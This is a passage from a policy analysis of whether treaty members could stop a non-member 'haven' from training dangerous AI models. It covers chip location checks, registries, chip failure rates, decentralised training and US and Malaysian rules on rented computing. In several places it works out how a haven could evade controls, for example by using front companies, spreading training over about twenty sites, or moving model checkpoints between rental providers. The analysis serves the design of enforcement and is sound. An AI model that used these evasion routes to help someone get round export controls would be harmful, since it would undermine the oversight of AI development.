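In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an assessment comparing the delay method with GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only the delay method and in-person inspections passed. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the assessment in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

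The CSET team then compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results, and warns that the delay method has serious limitations. He expects it to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

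The Supermicro case shows how location checks and inspections could support each other. An inspector who compares labels with a list may accept a dummy server, but a dummy has no working chip to sign a reply to a location check. The smugglers could still claim that the servers were in storage and switched off. The rules would therefore have to treat a long failure to reply as a warning sign and limit how long an owner may leave new chips unplugged.

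Suppliers could also hold back each delivery until the chips in the previous one had responded to a check. Suppose the haven's front company ordered 6,600 chips in twelve monthly lots of 550, and sent each lot to the haven as soon as it arrived. With monthly checks, the supplier would probably notice after one or two lots and stop. The haven would get 550 to 1,100 chips from each front company, so it would need six to twelve companies to get all 6,600, and each would have to pass the supplier's background checks. This would do much to protect a treaty if the danger came from tens of thousands of smuggled chips, but one lot of 550 would be more than enough to break the MIRI limit within ninety days.

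A missed reply shows that a chip is not where its owner says it is, but not where it has gone. The coalition would need other intelligence to connect chips missing from Thailand with a building in the haven. It could narrow the search by watching the few states that had refused to sign.

### Registries and informants

A location check is useful only if somebody knows where each chip should be. IAPS therefore suggests combining it with a central registry of chips. CNAS recommends requiring owners to notify the American government whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip. With such a registry, officials could look for chips that a maker had shipped but nobody had switched on. They would also have known how many chips Megaspeed should have, without relying on a newspaper's comparison of two counts.

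Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Not knowing the user is a serious problem for controls on rented computing, but a haven that wants the chips on its own soil has to move them there, and location checks would be meant to detect that movement.

Informants may be more useful than any technical check when the whole operation is small. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a chip company paid a fine as large as Seagate's $300 million, the informant would receive between $30 million and $90 million, which might persuade a clerk at a freight company to come forward. The haven would not pay American fines, so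 informants would be paid only if a supplier or broker was caught and paid one. The bill would require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which is slow if the training run takes 90 days.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

The main American bill on location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times'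 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final version of the defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

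Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates where chips are. It also plans to inspect chips after delivery, but has not said what will happen to customers who don't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute in January 2026.

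The new requirement applies to rental companies, so a haven could try to buy from other kinds of owners, such as universities or industrial firms. The Chip Security Act would reach further, but the version Cotton introduced requires makers to add the security features before they export a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Millions of H100-equivalents have already left the United States and Taiwan without these features. Makers could add software checks to some of these chips later, if the owners agreed to install them. A haven would do better to buy from owners who had not installed the checks, many of whom will soon want to replace their H100s with newer chips.

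## What stockpiled and older chips can train, and how long they keep working

A company that sells off 1,000 used H100s is selling enough computing power to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. The same chips would need 40 years to match the training of a leading model from 2025. What a haven can train after suppliers cut it off therefore depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they last. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the length of a run:

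days = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Scher and colleagues put an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 10^15. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chip achieves 40% of its peak speed, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day of 86,400 seconds.

The table applies the formula to several stocks of chips, including A100s, the generation before the H100. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

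| Chips | 10^24 operations (MIRI limit) | 3 × 10^26 (the example run) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 1,500 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 A100s | 3 months | 76 years | 127 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 24 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 2.4 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 A100s | 22 hours | 9 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 months | 5 months |

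A small country might already own 1,000 H100s for its universities. That would be enough to break a strict halt but too few for a frontier run. With 10,000, the haven could finish the example run in about two and a half years, and treaty members would have a fair chance of finding a site that size before the run ended.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, rather than the five years in the table. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, so their chips work two and a half times as fast as the table assumes. A skilled team could probably manage this, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. A newly hired team might do much worse, and at 20% utilisation it would take twice as long as the table shows.

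### Older chips

An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 3,200 of them match the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. For a team that can train in 8-bit arithmetic, matching those H100s would take about 6,300 A100s, because the A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point operations.

Older chips also use more power for the same work. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but it takes 3,200 A100s to match 1,000 H100s. A site with that many A100s would need about 2.6 megawatts, compared with 1.4 for the H100s. Replacing the haven's 100,000 H100s would take 320,000 A100s and about 260 megawatts.

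Memory adds little to this penalty for the larger version of the A100, which holds 80 gigabytes, as much as an H100, and reads about 2 trillion bytes a second. It has to do only about 150 operations per byte to stay busy, half as many as an H100, so it spends less time waiting for data. The smaller version holds 40 gigabytes, so the haven would need 400 of them just to hold a model with a trillion weights during training.

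Networking is more of a problem. A100 clusters commonly have links of 200 gigabits a second per chip, half the usual speed for H100s. In the earlier example of a model with 400 billion weights, each chip sends 25 gigabytes at every step and the calculation takes two seconds. A step would take 2.5 seconds on H100s and 3 seconds on the larger number of A100s, so the run would take a fifth longer. Good engineers can avoid some of this delay by sending data while the chips calculate.

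A cluster with more chips also fails more often, and in ordinary training a single failed chip can stop the whole run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 56.6 hours, at best, between failures in a cluster of 3,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 1.7 hours and one of 320,000 about every half hour. If each restart took ten minutes, the larger cluster would lose almost a third of its time. The A100 has about a third as many memory errors per chip as the H100, according to the same paper, but memory causes only a small share of failures.

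Chips from 2017 would still be good enough to break a strict halt. The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024, as Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about an eighth of an H100's rate. At 40% utilisation, Summit's chips could have performed 10^24 operations in nine days, but the example run would have taken them seven years.

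### How quickly chips fail

The MIRI Technical Governance Team count on a haven's chips wearing out, and some analysts expect this to happen fast. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, puts their useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who said chips under a typical AI workload last three years at most.

Goedecke traced this claim to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which quoted an interview probably from a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. He points out that such insiders have a reason to sound confident, and that someone who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it.

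His counter-evidence includes Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in saying their chips last. A study of Titan, the supercomputer that Summit replaced, is better evidence because it tracked individual chips. In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95% of the chips survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. But Titan's chips drew only about a third as much power as an H100, so they were under less strain.

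The most quoted failure rate for modern chips is 9% a year, which SpaceDaily attributes to a Meta study of Llama. It appears to come from a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100s, during which Meta blamed 220 interruptions on faulty chips or their memory. Some of those chips probably worked again after a repair. If all the failures were permanent and continued at that rate, half the chips would still be working after a little over seven years.

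*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has described much higher failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. These rates seem to cover all hardware, not just accelerators. They are a useful guide to what might happen if the vendor refused to help and the haven could repair nothing itself.

| Evidence | What it measures | Left of 100,000 chips after three years |
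|---|---|---|
| Google architect, in CITP | One person's estimate | Almost none |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures, if nobody repairs any | 16,000 to 48,000 |
| Meta, in SpaceDaily | Chip failures during training, if all are permanent | 75,000 |
| Titan, in Goedecke | Chips surviving in the best-cooled part | More than 95,000 |

Chip failures would do little to stop a 90-day training run. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the haven would lose about 2,300 of its 100,000 chips during the run. At IBM's highest failure rate and with no repairs, it would lose about 14,000, and the run would take 98 days instead of 90.

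Waiting for stockpiled chips to fail works better against a haven that hasn't started training or wants to train many models. But even the 16,000 chips left after three years in IBM's worst case could perform 10^24 operations in less than two days. The example run would take them about a year and a half, or longer as more of them failed.

### Losing the maker's support

A cluster needs constant maintenance. Technicians restart servers that hang, replace fans, power supplies and cables, and send faulty accelerators back for repair. The chip maker supplies drivers, which let other software control the chips, and firmware, which runs on the chips themselves. It may also send engineers to deal with faults that the local team can't explain.

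A competent local team can do much of this work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, an American university computer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. The staff could clear many serious errors by resetting a chip or restarting its server, though one recovery took 23 hours. They replaced chips that kept failing. The average server was available 99.5% of the time.

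Cui and colleagues estimate that a large training job would need 5–20% more chips than it uses, to cover for those out of service. The haven would therefore have to buy 5,000 to 20,000 extra accelerators, for $150 million to $600 million, before suppliers cut it off. It could also take working parts from broken servers. Many companies make fans and power supplies, so a ban on these parts would be hard to enforce.

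Software support is easier to withdraw, but the haven would keep the copies it had, and ordinary Nvidia drivers do not need the company's permission each time they run. It would lose future corrections, though. On Delta, the least reliable part of the chip was a small control processor that Nvidia had added to speed up the driver's work. More than 99% of its errors left the chip unusable until someone restarted the server. Nvidia can reduce such faults with new software, but a haven without updates would keep having them. It couldn't easily write its own firmware either, because the chips accept only versions that carry Nvidia's digital signature.

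Lithography machines depend on their maker much more than accelerators do. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one. Even if current or future chips did have one, the haven could keep a remote command from reaching them by disconnecting its cluster from the internet during training and bringing in the training text on disks.

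A secret flaw might still let an intelligence service sabotage the cluster, for example through a driver update that the haven installed before the cutoff. A coalition could hardly rely on this, because the haven's engineers might find the flaw and members would struggle to test the attack without revealing it.

New chips could give makers more control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes circuits that would count a chip's operations and take up less than 1% of an H100's area. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Chips that a haven bought before then would not have these circuits.

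*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip, monitor its activity and control which other chips it can communicate with. An enclosure around the two would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to chips already in use. But somebody has to install it by hand, and a haven that had refused to sign the treaty would not let the installers in. The method is therefore useful mainly for chips in member states, including chips that might later leave.

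### Old chips against a fixed limit

A chip usually becomes obsolete before it breaks. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for frontier training, which it defined as training a model that was among the ten largest when published. For the V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years. The sample was only five designs, and the true figure is a little lower because developers often publish a model months after training it.

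Much of the public argument about chip lifespans is about obsolescence. The investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips keep their value for too long, according to Fortune (2025). SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia defended the industry's usual assumption of four to six years, while critics think two or three is more realistic. Burry may be right that an old chip earns too little to justify its place in an American data centre. That would help a haven, because owners would sell working chips sooner and for less.

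Obsolescence holds a haven back only if it has to keep up with others. Suppose its 100,000 chips can complete a leading training run in 90 days this year. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the recent growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. At that rate, the same chips would need 450 days to match next year's leading run and more than six years to match the following year's, so a haven that was competing would soon be unable to keep up.

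A treaty that froze its members' progress would remove this pressure. The haven could wait five years and then do the training run that would have taken ninety days at the start. If it lost 9% of its chips each year, it would have 62,000 left, and the run would take about 144 days, or less if training methods had improved. The resulting model would be as dangerous as one trained at the start, and members would have nothing better to defend themselves with.

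Supporters of a treaty like Belfield's can rely more on chip obsolescence, because the treaty's members would keep improving their models. The haven could still train a harmful model, but it would be less likely to have the most capable model in the world.

The MIRI draft could reduce this problem by having members use the years of the halt to find and remove old chips. Waiting for the chips to fail would not be enough, at least for a limit of 10^24 operations. If 9% of the chips failed each year, a stock of 100,000 H100s would take about 60 years to shrink to the 320 that could reach that limit in ninety days. The failure rate would almost certainly rise as the chips aged, but it would have to rise a great deal to make the stock harmless within a decade.

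### Splitting a run between sites

A haven could make its cluster harder to find by spreading the chips over many buildings. It might also have to spread them out if no single site had enough power. Large companies already train across buildings. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, although it has not said how many or how far apart they were.

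Ordinary training is hard to run over slow connections because the machines exchange data at every step. Epoch AI calculated the time needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over typical home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo avoid most of the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. Each site then sends only the overall change to its copy, often compressed, and updates the copy with the average of all the sites' changes.

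*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed example, a project that rewarded outside participants for training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Anyone with enough hardware could join, and the software checked that each contribution improved the model.

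Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% under the same conditions. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, but Meta had trained Llama 2 on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 is a low standard for comparison because it was released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024.

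Covenant-72B is more worrying for a strict halt than for a treaty aimed at frontier models. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the MIRI limit, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). The training used about 20 sites, each with eight B200s, according to Import AI. A haven could buy about 160 B200s much more easily than 100,000 H100s.

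Google DeepMind has tested the idea under more controlled conditions. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. In the team's benchmark tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for the ordinary method.

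The method also suits old and unreliable chips, because one site can fail without stopping the others. When Douillard's team simulated frequent hardware failures, the method spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the ordinary method. They also combined two generations of Google's chips in a single run without losing quality. A haven that had collected used chips from many sellers would benefit from both features.

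Splitting a training run across sites takes more computing power. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Epoch AI extended this trend to 10,000 sites and got a factor of six. The table applies the same trend to the haven's 100,000 H100s, though nobody has tested it at anything like this scale.

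| Number of sites | H100s at each | Power for each site | Extra compute needed | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | None | 90 days |
| 20 | 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.8 times as much | About 5 months |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 2.5 times as much | About 7 months |
| 6,250 | 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5.5 times as much | About 16 months |

The true penalty may be smaller. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites a study in which low-communication methods worked better as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. A small country training across a few sites could also avoid much of the penalty by laying its own cables between them. In Douillard's simulation, ordinary training across eight data centres needed 198 gigabits a second, which a single pair of optical fibres can easily carry. Low-communication methods would matter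 more if some of the sites were abroad.

Twenty sites look like a good compromise for the haven, because each would need about as much power as a medium-sized factory and the run would still finish in about five months. Intelligence services can probably find 10,000 chips in one place, but 5,000 would be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run.

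Splitting the chips into groups of 16 would be much less practical. Scher and colleagues included memory in their limit on unmonitored clusters partly to prevent this. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 80 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight. Using 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that small would take about 600 trillion tokens, some 40 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and the haven would probably run out of good text long before that. The memory limit would not stop a run of 10^24 operations, however, since a model of that size would need only about 2 trillion tokens.

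Developers are trying to get round the memory limit by dividing the model between sites. *Orion-100B*, by Cruz, describes how his company, Macrocosmos, tested this on a model with 100 billion weights. The test used 48 A100s in five American data centres, with no two neighbouring parts of the model in the same place. Each copy of the model was spread over 16 chips, which passed their results along a chain. The company compressed those results 64-fold to send them over the internet. Macrocosmos says the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one building.

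The test lasted only two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, so it doesn't show that the method produces a good model. At the pace Cruz reports, the 48 chips would need about seven years to reach 10^24 operations. But if the method works with many more chips, capping the memory at each site would no longer limit model size.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, is easier to split across sites than the earlier stages of training. Each site can make attempts separately and needs updated weights only from time to time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that much of the computing in very large projects will go into this kind of work. Another decentralised project, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for an existing model with 32 billion weights. A haven could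 likewise start with a published model and improve it on scattered older chips.

Epoch AI expects training large models over the internet to be technically feasible, but doubts that such models will catch up with the frontier this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. The compute used by these projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they will struggle to attract enough chips. A haven with a sovereign fund would not depend on outside contributors, so that forecast is less relevant to it than the evidence that the methods work.

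Because several sites can share a training run, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Splitting a run makes the buildings harder to find, but the haven still has to obtain just as many chips, or more if it wants to finish in the same time. Tracking would help much less with chips the haven bought before the system existed. Members would have to estimate the size of that stock from old sales records, customs data and informants, and could be wrong by thousands of chips.

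## Rented computing and how small states have responded to chip controls

By tracking chips from the factory, treaty members would know where the chips were, but somebody in another country might be using them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to new American rules, describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting them. The customer sends its program and training text over a network and collects the trained model the same way, so no chip has to cross a border.

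One cluster can involve companies from several countries. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor. YTL, a Malaysian group, ran the data centre. Malaysia had authority over the building, Singapore over Speedmatrix's parent company and the United States over future chip deliveries, but none of them could easily see the whole arrangement.

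### Renting chips abroad and renting them out

The firm in the example could rent chips in other countries instead of bringing them to the haven. Its run would take 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 90 days). At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100, renting them would cost $540 million, less than a fifth of the $3 billion needed to buy the chips. Reaching the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost less than $2 million, which a small company could afford without money from a sovereign fund.

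Rented computing seems easier to control than a stockpile because the provider could cut the firm off at any moment, but a cutoff would end the training run only if other providers refused the firm too. Training programs regularly save a copy of the model in case of a fault. For a model with a trillion weights, the copy takes up about 16 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it to another provider in under four hours. The firm might also rent from several providers from the start, or move every month, so that none of them saw more than part of the run.

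A haven could also buy chips and rent them to outsiders. A company in a member state could then train a forbidden model without moving any of its engineers. Members could make this illegal, but they would struggle to detect it from network traffic, because the training text for a large run fits on a few hard disks.

Renting out chips could be a good business for a haven. If it rented out 100,000 H100s for every hour of a year at $2.50 each, it would earn about $2.2 billion and recover the price of the chips in roughly 16 months, not counting electricity and staff. A haven that depended on rental income would want new chips to attract customers, so suppliers would have more influence over it than over a haven that served a single client for a single training run.

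### The AI Diffusion Rule

American export policy is the nearest thing to a real test of how host states respond to pressure, although it aimed to keep computing power from China rather than to limit AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule put Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the middle of three tiers, between 18 close allies and the countries under arms embargoes, which gave each a national allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents.

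The rule was meant to give large clusters of advanced chips to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Approved companies could build data centres in the middle tier outside the national allowances. Under conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company from a top-tier country could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

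A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in the haven under these limits, so two such companies could have installed more than the example run needs. But the companies would have owned the chips and could have lost their approval if they let a customer misuse them.

The bargain was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The episode therefore gives no evidence of whether middle-tier states would have accepted the conditions. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its withdrawal shows that a supplier may back down when its allies and its own companies object.

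For the next year and a half, the department enforced its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in countries it already considered risky, and against companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an arms embargo (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The UAE was one of the risky countries until July 2026, so an Emirati company needed a US licence to buy these chips. Most buyers in Malaysia, which was not considered risky, could order them without one.

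### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent computing time on advanced chips that they could not buy. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of these chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but the ban did not clearly cover a data centre that sold computing time to such a company. The National Law Review (2026) reports that demand for the chips then rose in China's neighbours, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

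The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tries to close this gap. It requires licences in three situations.

| What needs a licence | Where | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and servers, whatever their use | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier sends monthly reports |
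| Advanced chips and servers, whatever their use | United Arab Emirates | Government agencies and approved companies |
| Advanced chips for a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to Chinese and certain other companies | Every country except the United States | Data centres that provide this computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops |

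According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the department chose the five countries in the first row because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and it can add others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, though the department had already kept that requirement for the UAE in July, when it relaxed other controls on the country.

The unit in the third row is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bits per operation. The United States also uses it to limit chip sales to China. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12 million. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72, would also exceed it. The limit applies to the total TPP a data centre provides to all its covered customers combined. Covered customers are companies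 with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

A data centre could rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this part of the rule. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would reach the MIRI limit in 38 days but would need more than ten years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10^26. A treaty that supervised only the largest runs could copy the American limit, while a strict halt would need a much lower one.

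A customer would need 133 data centres to collect 100,000 chips in lots of 757. To cover similar arrangements, the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work over a physical or digital connection. That should catch an operator who splits a cluster between two buildings. It may work less well if the customer rents from unrelated companies and links the sites itself, because each provider would know only about its own share.

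A chip seller now has to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the department presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Providers also have to look for middlemen, such as a Singaporean customer training a model for a Chinese client.

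A January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China had already required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. A haven that tried to rent H200s from a Chinese company might therefore face this check, though American officials would struggle to enforce it.

The US Commerce Department treats switching chips to a forbidden use as a new transfer, so an operator may need a licence for chips that have been in the same building for years (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A treaty coalition could apply the same rule to chips a state has already stockpiled, but it would only work against operators that still wanted new chips or American business.

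Data centres that already served covered customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". This ninety-day grace period is as long as the example run, so a customer with a large enough cluster could start on the day the rule took effect and finish before the deadline.

When deciding on a licence, US officials will consider the quality of the host country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may consider restricting imports from them. This comes close to what a treaty coalition would do to a haven, since a whole country could lose trade because of what its data centres allow.

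### Weak points in the rule

WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of this. The department used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. The department also now claims that its 2023 rule always covered a data centre if a Chinese company accounted for more than half of its use. A court might reject some of these claims. A treaty coalition could avoid this problem if its members passed clear laws on rented computing when they joined.

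The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that never leave the country have not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company could still rent computing there. If a treaty had a similar gap, a firm based in a haven could do its forbidden training in the largest member state.

The nationality test would cause a treaty more trouble. Under the American rule, a provider checks where a customer and its owners come from, so the firm in the example would pass because it comes from a member state. Treaty members would have to ask how large a customer's training run was and whether anyone had approved it.

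Providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so they can calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute without reading its data. For example, a customer that has rented fewer than about 280,000 H100-hours cannot have used them to perform 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. Adding up a customer's hours across several providers would require a shared register that lists customers under their real names.

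### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to move American AI chips, including those only passing through the country. Companies had to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting the chips and report any reason to suspect misuse, according to Today Headline's *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling*. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* said the measure in effect made Malaysia an extension of American export controls.

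The fear of losing chips was probably one cause, but it is hard to separate from trade policy. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that the United States had threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff the same month and warned it about goods shipped through it to other countries. An analyst quoted by Wong thought the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of chip controls. Both explanations fit the timing, and the government may not have distinguished between them.

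The permits did not stop the leaks. The rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips that turned up in Shanghai had reached its Malaysian customer in late 2025, several months after the permit system began. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them, and that another ministry was still studying whether existing laws could be used against the practice (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)).

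Wong wrote that chips would need permits to enter Malaysia as well as to leave it. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) mentions only export, transit and transshipment. The narrower description fits better with Johari's admission that his officials did not know who was importing the chips. An export permit rule catches only owners who apply for a permit, and the system did not cover renting because rented chips stay in Malaysia.

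Malaysia did more after the United States acted in November 2026. On 12 November, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By 24 November, after the new rule and an American blacklisting, officials were checking the company and the police were running their own investigation. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the American rules, "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Chip controls look like a more likely cause here than in 2025, although the government was also dealing with a public scandal.

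The industry is large enough to explain this willingness. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. But CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would take only 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. A government could accept that loss if it thought the issue important enough.

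Malaysia also limited its help. It plans a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and imported chips, but they will have to disclose only the chips under American controls, not those from Huawei, for example. In December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would let the United States decide where American companies could export the chips they make in Malaysia, but would not accept similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was talking about factories, not rented computing, but the planned law makes much the same distinction.

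Even a willing government may not be able to do what a supplier asks. Johari's ministry had no details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, said that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the computers inside. The government expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, while the American deadline for existing services falls in February.

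### The Emirates' break with Chinese suppliers

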